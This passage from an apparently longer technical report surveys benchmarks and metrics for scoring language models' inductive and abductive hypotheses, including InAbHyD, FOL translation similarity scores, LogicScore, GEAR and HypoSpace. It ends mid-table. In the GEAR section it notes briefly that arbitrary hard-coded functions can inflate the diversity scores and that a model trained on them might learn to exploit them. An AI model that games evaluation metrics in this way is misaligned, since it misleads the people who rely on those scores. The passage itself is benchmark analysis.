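| Hidden fact | Type of reasoning | Known facts | Observations | Answer |
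|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property of a concept | Induction | Amy, Pamela and Jerry are dalpists | Amy, Pamela and Jerry are rainy | Dalpists are rainy |
| Membership of a concept | Abduction | Dalpists are liquid, rainy and brown | Jerry is liquid, rainy and brown | Jerry is a dalpist |
| Link between two concepts | Both | Amy, Pamela and Jerry are dalpists | Amy, Pamela and Jerry are rompuses | Dalpists are rompuses |

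### Weak accuracy, strong accuracy and quality

An answer is weakly correct if its hypotheses explain all the observations, and strongly correct if they exactly match the hidden facts. Weak and strong accuracy are the shares of puzzles with weakly and strongly correct answers.

The third score, quality, measures simplicity. It follows Occam's razor, the principle that the simpler of two theories is better if they are otherwise equal. Sun and Saparov reward hypotheses that each explain many observations. Let $H$ be the model's set of hypotheses, $H^*$ the hidden facts, and $n(h)$ the number of times that hypothesis $h$ serves as a premise in the proofs of the observations. If $H$ explains every observation, its quality is

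$$q(H) = \frac{\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H} n(h)}{\frac{1}{|H^*|}\sum_{h \in H^*} n(h)}$$

Otherwise the score is 0. The numerator is the average number of uses per hypothesis in the answer, and the denominator is the same average for the hidden facts, so the hidden facts score 1.

IBE-Eval had already scored parsimony in 2024, though Sun and Saparov believed that earlier evaluations of induction and abduction had not considered simplicity. InAbHyD's score differs in that it compares answers with a known best answer.

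### A small ontology

One of the published puzzles has a tree of height 2. Rompuses, sarpers and gergits are all dalpists. Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper and Jerry is a dalpist. The observations are that all three are rainy, and the hidden fact is that dalpists are rainy.

To prove that Amy is rainy, a program derives "Amy is a dalpist" from "Amy is a rompus" and then uses the hypothesis that dalpists are rainy. The proof for Pamela is similar, and Jerry's has only one step. Each of the three proofs uses the hypothesis once, so $n = 3$. The table applies the formula to this answer and to four others.

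| Answer | Explains all three? | Uses of each hypothesis | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalpists are rainy | Yes | 3 | 3/3 = 1 |
| Dalpists are rainy; rompuses are rainy | Yes | 3, 1 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Rompuses are rainy; sarpers are rainy; Jerry is rainy | Yes | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| Amy is rainy; Pamela is rainy; Jerry is rainy | Yes | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| Rompuses are rainy; sarpers are rainy | No | – | 0 |

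The first four answers are all weakly correct, but only the first is strongly correct. The second is redundant because its second hypothesis already follows from its first. The fourth only repeats the observations, and it passes the weak test because every statement follows from itself. Each hidden fact has about three observations, so repeating all of them gives a quality of about a third, regardless of the puzzle's size.

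Quality gives no partial credit for coverage. The last answer explains two of the three observations but scores 0, the same as an answer that explains none.

### How the scores change with the size of the puzzle

Sun and Saparov tested Llama 3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and a version of Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. All five date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results are more useful for comparing the scores than for judging current models. Each setting had 100 puzzles, so an accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

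With one hidden fact and a tree of height 1, every model had weak and strong accuracy above 80% on all three kinds of puzzle. Accuracy fell as the trees grew. On trees of height 4, Gemma's weak accuracy was nearly 50% when the hidden fact was a membership but about 10% when it was a link between concepts. Sun and Saparov suggest that a model can find a membership by looking up which concept has the observed property, without working through the tree.

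They then hid several facts in each puzzle. The table shows the average size of these puzzles.

| Average number of | Height 1 | Height 2 | Height 3 | Height 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden facts | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Observations | 10.0 | 11.8 | 15.2 | 20.0 |
| Known facts | 9.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 | 46.8 |

Between heights 1 and 2, accuracy fell from above 80% to below 50% for every model except GPT-4o. The extra hidden facts alone can't explain this drop. A model that found each hidden fact independently with probability 0.93 would solve 80% of puzzles with three hidden facts and about 78% with 3.5. Sun and Saparov attribute the drop to the combination of several hypotheses with a branching tree.

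Hidden facts can also depend on one another. In one puzzle, Debra, Barbara and Edward are large. The known facts imply that Debra and Barbara are dalpists, but none of them is about Edward. The hidden facts include "Dalpists are large" and "Edward is a dalpist", and both are needed to prove that Edward is large. A grader therefore has to test the whole set of hypotheses at once.

At height 4, every model explained all the observations in at least 20% of puzzles, but strong accuracy and quality were extremely low. The models often found valid hypotheses that were not the simplest ones. A grader that checked only validity would give these hypotheses full credit, and one that checked only for an exact match would score them the same as false ones.

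Showing the models eight solved puzzles helped a little. Strong accuracy and quality improved at heights 3 and 4 when the solved puzzles had trees of the same height, but those with trees of height 1 made no significant difference. Training for reasoning, as in the R1-based model, helped only moderately.

Sun and Saparov also read the faulty answers. Some reversed a rule, giving "Rompuses are dalpists" instead of "Dalpists are rompuses". Others added a redundant rule about a subtype, repeated an observation or named a concept that wasn't in the puzzle. Some confused people with concepts, as in "Lompee is Frank" for "Frank is a lompee". A person might treat "Lompee is Frank" as clumsy wording, but a program that turns sentences into formulas can't make that allowance.

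### Equally simple answers

Quality does not always identify a single best answer. In another published puzzle, Sharon, Nicole and Raymond are gergits, gergits are dalpists, and all three people are moderate. The hidden fact is that gergits are moderate. "Dalpists are moderate" also explains all three observations, and the proofs use it three times, so it has the same quality as the hidden fact, although it is wrong under strong accuracy.

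DEER's example about cats, dogs and other good companions had the same problem, because the facts did not settle how far to generalize. Most people would prefer the narrower rule here because nobody has observed any other moderate dalpists, but the formula has no term for unsupported predictions. In the puzzles with a single hidden property, the program always attaches the property to the concept at the top of the tree, so no broader rule exists.

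The score also depends on what counts as one hypothesis. If a model could write "Amy, Pamela and Jerry are all rainy" as a single hypothesis, the proofs would use it three times and its quality would be 1, although it only repeats the observations. InAbHyD's simple sentence patterns prevent this. A grader for less restricted answers would need another way to measure the length or complexity of each hypothesis.

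Such a grader would also need to test for consistency. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so a model that wrote "Amy is cold" and "Amy is not cold" would otherwise get credit for explaining any observation.

### Why predicate names matter to a prover

InAbHyD avoids the hardest part of checking ordinary language, translating it into logic, because its puzzles start as formulas that a fixed grammar turns into English. With ordinary sentences, a language model usually has to write the formulas, and the prover uses them even if the translation is wrong.

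A prover will reject a formula with a syntax error, but it will accept a well-formed mistranslation without warning. Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2025), in *Assessing the Sensitivity and Alignment of FOL Closeness Metrics*, give the example "Two major types of reasoning rules are inductive and deductive reasoning". The reference formula states that every major form of argument is either inductive or deductive, but not both. A model's translation left out the condition about major forms of argument and replaced the exclusive "or" with an inclusive one. A prover would run on this formula and could reach a wrong verdict.

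Even a good translation can fail if its predicate names differ from those in the other formulas. For "All eels are fish", GPT-4o produced three translations:

$$\forall x\,(\mathrm{Eel}(x) \rightarrow \mathrm{Fish}(x)) \qquad \forall x\,(\mathrm{IsEel}(x) \rightarrow \mathrm{IsFish}(x)) \qquad \forall x\,(\mathrm{E}(x) \rightarrow \mathrm{F}(x))$$

A person can see that all three express the same idea, but a prover treats predicate names as arbitrary labels, so it treats "Eel" and "IsEel" as unrelated. One formula follows from another only if it is true in every possible world where the other is true. If a world's only object has the property "IsEel" but not "Eel", "Fish" or "IsFish", the first formula is true because nothing is an "Eel", and the second is false. So neither formula entails the other, and a prover that reports them as different is working correctly.

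The mismatch can make the grader reject a correct hypothesis. Suppose the known fact is $\mathrm{Eel}(\mathrm{Ella})$, the observation is $\mathrm{Fish}(\mathrm{Ella})$, and a translator turns the correct hypothesis into the second formula. The prover can't derive $\mathrm{IsEel}(\mathrm{Ella})$ from $\mathrm{Eel}(\mathrm{Ella})$, so it finds no proof of the observation.

Adding the rule $\forall x\,(\mathrm{Eel}(x) \leftrightarrow \mathrm{IsEel}(x))$, and a similar one for fish, repairs the proof. But somebody must first decide that the two names mean the same thing, so the original wording problem remains on a smaller scale. This decision can be harder than it is for eels. In another example from Thatikonda and colleagues, the reference describes people who are enrolled in an academic program and do not "Work" full-time, while one translation uses the predicate "CanWorkFullTime". These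 predicates differ because someone who can work full-time may not do so. NLProlog, the solver in IBE-Eval, accepts names with similar embeddings as matches, which would connect "Eel" to "IsEel" but might also connect opposites.

A translator can instead handle all the sentences of a problem together, and then any names will do as long as they are consistent. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Entailment-Preserving First-order Logic Representations in Natural Language Entailment*, score translations in a way that suits this approach. They translate the premises and the conclusion, run a prover, and check whether its verdict matches the known entailment label, so they need no reference formula. However, a correct verdict doesn't guarantee a correct translation. If the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, a translation with mismatched names will also fail to produce a proof, and so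 will match the label.

### Comparing a formula with a reference formula

If a reference formula exists, a researcher can also score a translation by how closely it resembles the reference. Thatikonda and colleagues tested six such scores. BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore treat the formulas as sentences. Smatch++ compares graphs of the formulas' structure. Logical equivalence compares the formulas' truth values and largely ignores their wording.

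They took 1,689 reference formulas from FOLIO, a dataset of reasoning problems with formulas for each sentence, and 1,000 from a larger collection called MALLS. They then made five kinds of change to each formula where possible:

- They swapped "for all" ($\forall$) and "there exists" ($\exists$).
- They removed each negation and added one to each predicate that had none.
- They swapped "and" and "or".
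- They deleted all the operators and joined the remaining predicates with "or".
- They replaced the predicate names and other words with single letters.

The table gives the average similarity between the original and the changed formulas in FOLIO, where 1 means that the score registers no difference.

| Change | BLEU | ROUGE | METEOR | BERTScore | Smatch++ | Logical equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
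| "For all" / "there exists" | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Negations | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| "And" / "or" | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Operators deleted | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Names replaced by letters | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.97 |

BLEU is too sensitive to changes in text. Replacing the names in a formula with letters keeps its structure but lowers BLEU to 0.25. The logical equivalence score barely changes (0.97), which is right only if the other formulas in the problem use the same letters.

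Smatch++ is most sensitive to negation, which lowers its score to 0.38 on FOLIO and 0.09 on MALLS. Both are lower than when all the operators are missing. Swapping "and" and "or" lowers logical equivalence more than it lowers any of the other five scores. This makes sense for a score based on truth values, since "$P$ and $Q$" and "$P$ or $Q$" have the same truth value in only two of the four possible cases.

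Swapping "all" and "some" changes the meaning of a sentence but barely changes any of the scores. On FOLIO, this is partly because only 61% of the formulas contained a quantifier to swap. But on MALLS, where 99% did, all six scores were still between 0.94 and 0.99.

BERTScore never falls below 0.88. It gives 0.96 to formulas with reversed negations, just as it barely penalizes "never" in an ordinary sentence.

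A large drop in score isn't always correct, because some of the changed formulas mean the same as the originals. To illustrate the deletion of operators, Thatikonda and colleagues turn $\forall x\,(\neg W(x,C) \rightarrow A(x,C))$ into $W(x,C) \lor A(x,C)$. These formulas are equivalent under the usual convention that a formula without a quantifier applies to everything, since "if not $W$, then $A$" means the same as "$W$ or $A$". An ideal score would therefore be 1. Similarly, negating both sides of an exclusive "or" doesn't change its meaning. The experiment shows how much each score changes when a formula is altered, but not how often that change is justified.

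### Agreement with a judge

Thatikonda and colleagues also tested the scores on translations by a language model. GPT-4o wrote three formulas for each sentence, and they used each score to rank the three by similarity to the reference. After discarding cases with duplicate formulas, they had 728 sets of three from FOLIO and 402 from MALLS.

Another language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, produced these rankings. Thatikonda and colleagues chose it by comparing three models with three human annotators, who each had at least a master's degree in computer science or AI, on 87 FOLIO examples. They measured disagreement by the root mean square error (RMSE) between two sets of ranks, where 0 is perfect agreement. The error was 0.65 for o3-mini, 0.87 for GPT-4o and 0.89 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The annotators did not judge the main set of translations.

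| Score | RMSE against o3-mini, FOLIO | RMSE against o3-mini, MALLS |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| METEOR | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| ROUGE | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Smatch++ | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| BLEU | 1.01 | 0.85 |
| Logical equivalence | 1.13 | 1.03 |

BERTScore agreed best with the judge on both datasets. Averaging it with METEOR lowered the RMSE slightly, to 0.83 on FOLIO and 0.77 on MALLS. Ranking three items at random, without ties, gives an RMSE of about 1.15, so logical equivalence was close to chance on FOLIO. For three items, the rank correlation is $\rho = 1 - 0.75 \times \mathrm{RMSE}^2$. This gives BERTScore a correlation with the judge of about 0.46 on FOLIO and 0.53 on MALLS, and o3-mini a correlation with the annotators of about 0.68. These conversions are approximate because the rankings included some ties.

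The score that reacts least to reversed negations agrees best with the judge, probably in part because the judge's instructions asked for similarity to the reference, not the same meaning. The human instructions also favored similarity. Their example ranks an exact copy of "all squares are shapes" first and "whatever is not a shape is not a square" second, although the two are logically equivalent. Another likely reason is that GPT-4o's three translations often differed mainly in predicate names, as with the eels, and BERTScore gives partial credit for similar names.

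The judge, o3-mini, also ranked some translations oddly. In the published example of its output, it ranked $\mathrm{E}(x) \rightarrow \mathrm{F}(x)$ first for the sentence about eels and an exact copy of the reference second. All three annotators ranked the exact copy first and the version with single-letter predicates last.

Thatikonda and colleagues conclude that BERTScore, alone or with another metric, is the most reliable of these measures, but they don't recommend their method as a complete solution. Funakura, Kim and Mineshima (2025) give more reason for caution in *A Theorem-Proving-Based Evaluation of Neural Semantic Parsing*. They used both graph matching and a theorem prover to check models that translate sentences into formulas. Models that scored well on graph matching often failed to produce formulas equivalent to the references. Performance got worse as formulas became more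 complex, and the most common errors were in variables and predicate names. Rewriting the reference formulas in a simpler, standardized form helped.

### LogicScore: logical structure in long answers

Yan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Factual Accuracy*, propose LogicScore, which uses logic more loosely, without complete formulas. It evaluates long answers to questions that require facts from several documents. A language model splits the answer into short statements and extracts the things each statement connects. A program then searches backward from the correct answer for a chain of statements that reaches something named in the question.

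One of their questions asks who owns the record label of the guitarist on the *Top Gun* theme. The answer states that Steve Stevens played the guitar and released an album called *Atomic Playboys*, and that Warner Bros. Records belongs to Warner Music Group. It never states that Stevens recorded for Warner Bros., so the search fails even though the final answer is correct.

LogicScore reports three numbers. Completeness is 1 if the search finds a chain and 0 if it doesn't. Essentiality is the share of the answer's statements that belong to the chain, or 0 if there is no chain. Determinateness is 1 if another model, given only the question and the long answer, arrives at the same short answer. Like InAbHyD's quality score, essentiality is 0 for an incomplete explanation and falls when the explanation has unnecessary parts.

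Factual support and essentiality can differ widely. Yan and colleagues report that the sources supported Gemini 3 Pro's statements with a precision of 92.85%, but its essentiality was only 35.11%. Their results for single datasets are higher, from 38.98% to 53.93%. Low essentiality can come from incomplete answers, which contribute nothing to the score, as well as from padding. On MuSiQue, one of the three datasets, Gemini's completeness was 59.21% and its essentiality 38.98%, so about 66% of the statements in its complete answers belonged to the chain (38.98/59.21). For Claude 4.5 the figure was about 42%, although slightly more of its answers were complete.

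In a sample of 100 answers, LogicScore matched human judgment more closely than an LLM judge that graded the answers directly. Its correlation with human ratings of essentiality was 0.86 on MuSiQue and 0.94 on another dataset, compared with 0.74 and 0.71 for the judge.

Yan and colleagues state that a chain is not a proof. The search requires only that neighboring statements mention the same thing, so a statement that Stevens once visited the offices of Warner Bros. Records could complete the chain without showing that he recorded for the label. The result also depends on how well a language model splits the answer and identifies what each statement connects. The format may not suit open-ended questions or reasoning that doesn't form a single chain. LogicScore also can't check the explanation of a valid answer that the reference doesn't contain, because the search starts from the reference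 answer.

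## Running hypotheses as programs: GEAR

LogicScore starts from a known correct answer, and InAbHyD's quality score compares an answer with known hidden facts. *GEAR* (General Evaluation for Abductive Reasoning; He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) evaluates hypotheses without a reference. A language model writes each hypothesis as a program, and the evaluator runs the programs and compares their predictions. The scores cover the whole set of hypotheses, so a system does better if it finds several different ones that fit the same observations.

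He and colleagues object to benchmarks based on inference to the best explanation because, without an agreed meaning of "best", annotators pick one answer by their own judgment. They return to Peirce's broader idea of abduction, which doesn't require a single best hypothesis.

### Hypotheses as functions

GEAR treats an observation as an input-output pair and a hypothesis as a function $f$ from inputs to outputs. In an example from He and colleagues, the observations are that the floor is wet and the air is humid. The hypothesis "It rained" is a function that returns "wet" for the floor and "cloudy" for the sky. It has no useful output for "math", which is outside its domain.

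A hypothesis is consistent if $f(\text{in}_i) = \text{out}_i$ for every observation. Among consistent hypotheses, GEAR gives a higher rating to the more general one, which makes predictions for more inputs. He and colleagues take this criterion from the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that a theory that makes more predictions can be proved wrong in more ways.

In the GEAR paper's example, the inputs 1, 10 and 100 all give 1. Four hypotheses fit these observations: looking up the input in a stored list of only the three pairs, reversing its digits (10 becomes 01, or 1), dividing it by itself, and always answering 1. The table shows what each hypothesis predicts for other inputs.

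| Input | Lookup table | Reverse the digits | $x/x$ | Always 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | – | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 1 |

He and colleagues rank the hypotheses in this order, from least to most general. The middle of the ranking is debatable, since reversal works at 0 and $x/x$ doesn't. In programming, He and colleagues would rank reversal as more general than $x/x$ because it also works on text and lists.

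GEAR therefore compares hypotheses on a fixed, shared list of test inputs, the sample space $S$. Let $P_f$ be the set of pairs $(\text{in}, f(\text{in}))$ for the inputs in $S$ where $f$ gives an answer. Generalizability is the share of inputs with an answer, $|P_f|/|S|$. If $S$ is the whole numbers from 0 to 99, reversal scores 1 and $x/x$ scores 0.99.

### Measuring diversity by predictions

Two consistent hypotheses differ, according to GEAR, if they give different outputs for at least one input in $S$. Wording plays no part in this. He and colleagues measure the diversity of a set $F$ of $m$ hypotheses in two ways, with names borrowed from ecology. The γ-diversity is the average number of different predictions per input:

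$$\gamma(F;S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\,\Bigl|\bigcup_{f\in F} P_f\Bigr|$$

If every hypothesis covers all of $S$, it runs from 1, when they all agree everywhere, to $m$, when no two ever agree. The β-diversity is the average difference between two hypotheses in the set. It uses the Jaccard similarity that EntailmentBank's scoring program uses to match conclusions, subtracted from 1:

$$\beta(F;S) = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-\frac{|P_{f_i}\cap P_{f_j}|}{|P_{f_i}\cup P_{f_j}|}\right)$$

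(The published formula has $n$ in the fraction where it should have $m$.) In He and colleagues' example, two functions make predictions for the inputs 0, 1 and 2.

| Input | $f_1$ | $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |

The two functions produce four distinct input-output pairs on three inputs, so γ is 4/3. They share two of the four pairs, so β is $1 - 2/4 = 1/2$. For two functions that disagree on a share $d$ of the inputs, γ is $1+d$ and β is $2d/(1+d)$. A β of 1/2 therefore means they disagree on a third of the inputs, not half.

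Hypotheses that make the same predictions on $S$ count as one, even if they describe different causes. If $S$ contains only positive numbers, $x/x$ and "always 1" have a β of 0. Adding a single 0 to $S$ would separate them. The scores therefore depend on the choice of test inputs as well as on the hypotheses.

### Nine models on four benchmarks

He and colleagues tested nine language models from 2024 and 2025 on 100 problems from each of four benchmarks. In List Functions, the model must find the rule that turns one list of numbers into another. In ACRE, it must work out which objects switch a device on. In Mini-ARC and ARC-2025, it must find the rule that transforms one colored grid into another. Each problem came in versions with one to four observations (two to four for ACRE), for 1,500 versions in all.

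For each problem, a model wrote a one-sentence hypothesis and a Python function. It then saw its earlier hypotheses and had to propose one based on a different principle. GEAR scores only the function, so nobody checked whether the sentence described the same rule. The run ended after three bad hypotheses. A hypothesis was bad if its code didn't run, if it contradicted an observation, or if at least 80% of its predictions repeated those of earlier hypotheses.

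The models wrote 50,340 hypotheses, of which 17,835 (35%) were consistent with the observations, 28,159 contradicted an observation, and 4,346 were not usable programs. The stopping rule also gives a rough count of repeats. Nine models and 1,500 problems make 13,500 runs, so if every run ended with three bad hypotheses, there were 40,500 bad ones. Only 32,505 were inconsistent or unusable, so the other 8,000 or so, about 45% of the consistent hypotheses, must have fit the observations but repeated earlier predictions.

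| Model | Consistent (%) | γ | β | Generalizability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 71.7 | 2.27 | 0.49 | 0.95 |
| o4-mini | 67.1 | 2.33 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.7 | 1.19 | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 22.6 | 1.33 | 0.35 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 18.5 | 1.40 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.4 | 1.18 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| NextCoder 7B | 7.0 | 1.14 | 0.44 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.2 | 1.07 | 0.19 | 1.00 |

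Generalizability barely distinguishes the models. As He and colleagues acknowledge, the two best models score lowest on it because they solved more of the hard grid problems, where some programs never finished running on some inputs.

The ninth model, Llama 3.1 8B, has the highest β, 0.54, so choosing a model by β alone would mean choosing the worst one. Only 15% of its outputs were usable programs, and fewer than one in 200 of its hypotheses on ACRE were consistent. Since β uses only consistent hypotheses, a model that produces two very different ones and many failures can score higher than o1.

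The number of possible outputs also limits γ. In ACRE the device is either on or off, so γ cannot exceed 2. o4-mini scored 1.67 there but 3.42 on List Functions. If two ACRE hypotheses disagree on nearly every input, any third one must agree with one of them on each of those inputs. The stopping rule then marks it as a repeat, even if its idea is original.

He and colleagues also found that γ and β fell as they raised the number of observations from one to four, while the share of consistent hypotheses stayed about the same. More observations thus narrowed the range of hypotheses but did not make it harder to find one that fit.

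### The 80% figure and hidden cases

He et al. state that scoring against a single reference marks around 80% of equally plausible hypotheses as wrong. They give this figure in their introduction without a calculation, but it most likely comes from a simulation that measured how often consistent hypotheses failed on further cases from the same problem.

For each problem, GEAR took the hypotheses that fit the observations a model had seen and tested them on one to four hidden cases drawn from the benchmark's remaining examples, repeating the draw five times. A hypothesis passed if it got every hidden case right. The pass rate fell as the number of hidden cases rose, but some hypotheses still passed all four. If about a fifth pass, the benchmark's own test would reject about 80% of the hypotheses that fit the observations.

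"Equally plausible" here means only that the hypotheses fit the observations, and the hidden cases are new evidence. Suppose a model sees that the list [3, 1] becomes [1, 3]. "Sort the list" and "reverse the list" both fit. If a hidden case shows that [1, 2, 3] becomes [3, 2, 1], sorting was a reasonable guess that turned out to be false. It is then fair to mark the hypothesis wrong, but not to conclude that the model reasoned badly, because nothing in the first example favored reversing.

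BLEU's low scores for human explanations on ART were a different kind of rejection, because no evidence had refuted those explanations. A hypothesis passes a hidden case if it predicts the case correctly, whatever its wording or form. The simulation also gave models as few as one observation, while the benchmarks that He and colleagues call sparse give two or three. With less evidence, more guesses will fail later, so the 80% may partly reflect how few observations the models had.

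The simulation gives stronger support for another of He and colleagues' claims, that a hypothesis can pass the test without matching the reference rule. On ACRE, the hypotheses that passed all four hidden cases still had a γ of about 1.5. Because the output is only on or off, they must have disagreed with one another on about half of the possible inputs. A benchmark that counts them all as correct is accepting several different rules.

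He et al. ran a second simulation to test whether a higher GEAR score makes a hypothesis more likely to pass the hidden cases. They compared pairs of consistent hypotheses, scoring each by its generalizability and by how much it added to the γ and β of a small set of earlier ones. In most settings the higher-scoring hypothesis passed more often, though the advantage shrank as they added hidden cases. But they kept only earlier sets in which every hypothesis had failed the hidden cases. This selection creates part of the advantage, because a new hypothesis that copies a failed one will also fail, so a different one has a better chance of passing.

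### Functions that fit the data and are otherwise arbitrary

None of GEAR's three measures captures whether a hypothesis is plausible. Suppose the observations are again 1, 10 and 100, and $S$ is the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000. One set of hypotheses contains the three serious proposals from the earlier example. The other contains three programs that all return 1 for the observed inputs but return 2, 3 and 4, respectively, for every other input.

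| Set of hypotheses | All consistent? | Generalizability | γ | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the digits; $x/x$; always 1 | Yes | 1 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| 1 for the observed inputs, otherwise 2, 3 or 4 | Yes | 1 | 2.99 | 1.00 |

The arbitrary set scores higher on both diversity measures, and one could extend it forever with 5, 6, 7 and so on. None of the new programs would count as a repeat, since each agrees with the earlier ones only on the three observed inputs. He and colleagues tell models in the prompt not to hard-code the given pairs, but no measure checks whether the programs do.

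GEAR's consistency test is a strict version of the first factor in Bhagavatula and colleagues' formula for ART. GEAR has no counterpart to the second factor, the hypothesis's initial probability, so "Aliens ransacked the house" would pass. Preferring simple programs would remove many arbitrary functions, but it would bring back the question of how to measure simplicity.

The gap matters more when GEAR's scores become training signals, because a model may learn to exploit them. He et al. trained three small models to prefer usable code, then consistent hypotheses, then hypotheses with higher GEAR scores. The models got better at problems they had not seen. The accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B's first answer rose from 3.5% to 6.6%, which suggests that the model had not simply learned to write arbitrary functions. But most of this gain came from consistency, since training on consistency alone raised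 accuracy to 5.9%, while training on GEAR scores alone raised it only to 3.9%.

*AbductionBench* separately objects that GEAR never has a model choose among hypotheses, so it cannot measure whether a model that proposes good hypotheses can also recognize them.

### Listing every valid hypothesis

GEAR can show that several hypotheses fit the observations, but not how many others a model missed. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses three kinds of problem, each small enough for a program to list every valid hypothesis. In the first, a model gets the results of disturbing single parts of a network and proposes the network's structure. In the second, it gets a view of a pile of blocks from above and proposes how the blocks are stacked. In the third, it proposes logical formulas that would explain which offspring show a trait.

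A model makes as many proposals as there are valid hypotheses. Chen and colleagues then report the following three measures:

- **Validity** is the share of proposals that fit the observations.
- **Uniqueness** is the share that do not repeat an earlier proposal.
- **Recovery** is the share of all the valid hypotheses that the model found.

Validity alone can make a weak model look strong. On the hardest genetics problems, 68.1% of GPT-4o's proposals were valid, compared with 65.1% of GPT-5's. But GPT-4o kept repeating itself, so it recovered only 14.1% of the valid hypotheses, while GPT-5 recovered 48.0%.

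GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 did almost perfectly on the smaller network problems. When Chen and colleagues raised the number of valid networks to 160, every proposal was still valid, but the models recovered only 58% to 72% of the 160. A program that made 160 random picks from them, with no memory of its earlier picks, would be expected to recover $1-(159/160)^{160}$, or about 63%. The models had access to their earlier proposals and did little better.

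Chen and colleagues explain this with a calculation. If $K$ hypotheses together hold a share $\alpha$ of a model's probability, then $N$ independent samples contain at most $K + N(1-\alpha)$ different hypotheses on average. For example, when five hypotheses hold 95% of the probability, 100 samples contain at most ten different hypotheses on average. In their tests on the genetics problems, drawing more samples did not reliably help.

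They also applied the method to real data on six yeast genes. They listed the logical rules that fit the results of removing single genes and pairs of genes. The list got shorter as they added results for more pairs, and one pair, whose joint removal kills the cell, shortened it far more than the others. In a case like this, a researcher can count how many possible explanations each new observation rules out.

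HypoSpace and GEAR count hypotheses differently. For the genetics problems, HypoSpace treats two formulas as one only if simple rearrangement makes them identical. "$x$" and "$x$ and ($x$ or $y$)" are true in exactly the same cases, so GEAR would count them as one hypothesis, but HypoSpace counts them as two.

### What ordinary language would require

Most explanations in this report's earlier examples are not programs. He and colleagues argue that GEAR could still apply to them if evaluators had four things: a sample space, a way to derive predictions from a hypothesis, a test of whether two predictions mean the same, and a measure of size. The wet grass example illustrates these requirements. The table lists three explanations for the wet grass and what each would lead someone to expect.

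| Question | It rained | The sprinkler ran | There was heavy dew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the lawn wet? (observed) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the street wet? | Yes | No | No |
| Is the neighbor's lawn wet? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Did the water meter run? | No | Yes | No |

All three explanations are consistent, with γ = 7/4 and β ≈ 0.64. "There was heavy rain in the night" would have the same answers as "It rained", so it would not count as a new explanation. This deals with both problems that surface-matching metrics had with the example, because a paraphrase gets the same score and a different valid answer also gets credit.

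The four questions are the sample space. He and colleagues write that for hypotheses in ordinary language, the sample space can consist of questions without known answers, but it must contain many varied ones to show how the hypotheses differ. The answers also have to be derived from each hypothesis. A computer runs a Python function the same way every time, but a language model's answer to "If the sprinkler ran, is the street wet?" may vary. He and colleagues suggest repeated sampling, outside tools and calibration to reduce this variation.

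The evaluator then needs to decide whether "damp" and "wet" are the same answer, either by judging meaning or by translating both into a formal language. Size is also harder to define. A hundred questions about wet streets are worth less than ten on different topics, so He and colleagues would weight questions by the range of topics they cover instead of counting them. They see the main obstacle as reliably executing and comparing ambiguous text. He and Chen likewise say written hypotheses are hard to evaluate because ordinary language is ambiguous.

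### Scoring written hypotheses by what they predict

*BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) has ten simulated settings, such as the populations of predators and their prey. A "scientist" language model runs experiments in one of them and writes a short explanation of what it found. A "novice" model that has seen none of the experiments then predicts new outcomes from the explanation. A length limit keeps the scientist from simply passing on its data. The score based on these predictions may not be very reliable, however, since *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) reports that it had very high variance.

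Xie, Long and colleagues (2026) developed a more controlled version in *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*. They took mechanisms from published papers in 14 scientific fields, turned them into numerical models, and used these to generate outcomes for the conditions recorded in real datasets. An AI agent analyzes part of the data and writes a hypothesis in its own words. Each question about the hidden part is whether the outcome would rise, fall or stay the same if one condition changed, such as the concentration of a chemical.

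The agent doesn't answer these questions itself, because it could use patterns in the data that its hypothesis never mentions. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, reads only the hypothesis and the questions, and gives a probability $p_h(t \mid q)$ for each of the three possible answers $t$ to question $q$. With $\Delta(q)$ for the true answer and $Q$ for the set of questions, the two scores are

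$$\mathrm{MCA}(h) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\arg\max_t p_h(t \mid q)=\Delta(q)\bigr], \qquad \mathrm{MCNLL}(h) = -\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\log p_h(\Delta(q)\mid q)$$

MCA is the share of questions on which the most probable answer is correct. MCNLL, for which lower is better, penalizes confident mistakes. A question scores 0.51 if the true answer has a probability of 0.6, and 3.00 if it has a probability of 0.05.

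Xie and colleagues also scored texts whose quality they knew in advance. The table shows the scores of these texts and of two of the agents on 120 easy and 180 hard tasks.

| Text that the model read | MCA, easy (%) | MCA, hard (%) | MCNLL, easy | MCNLL, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True mechanism with equations and numbers | 96.8 | 97.5 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
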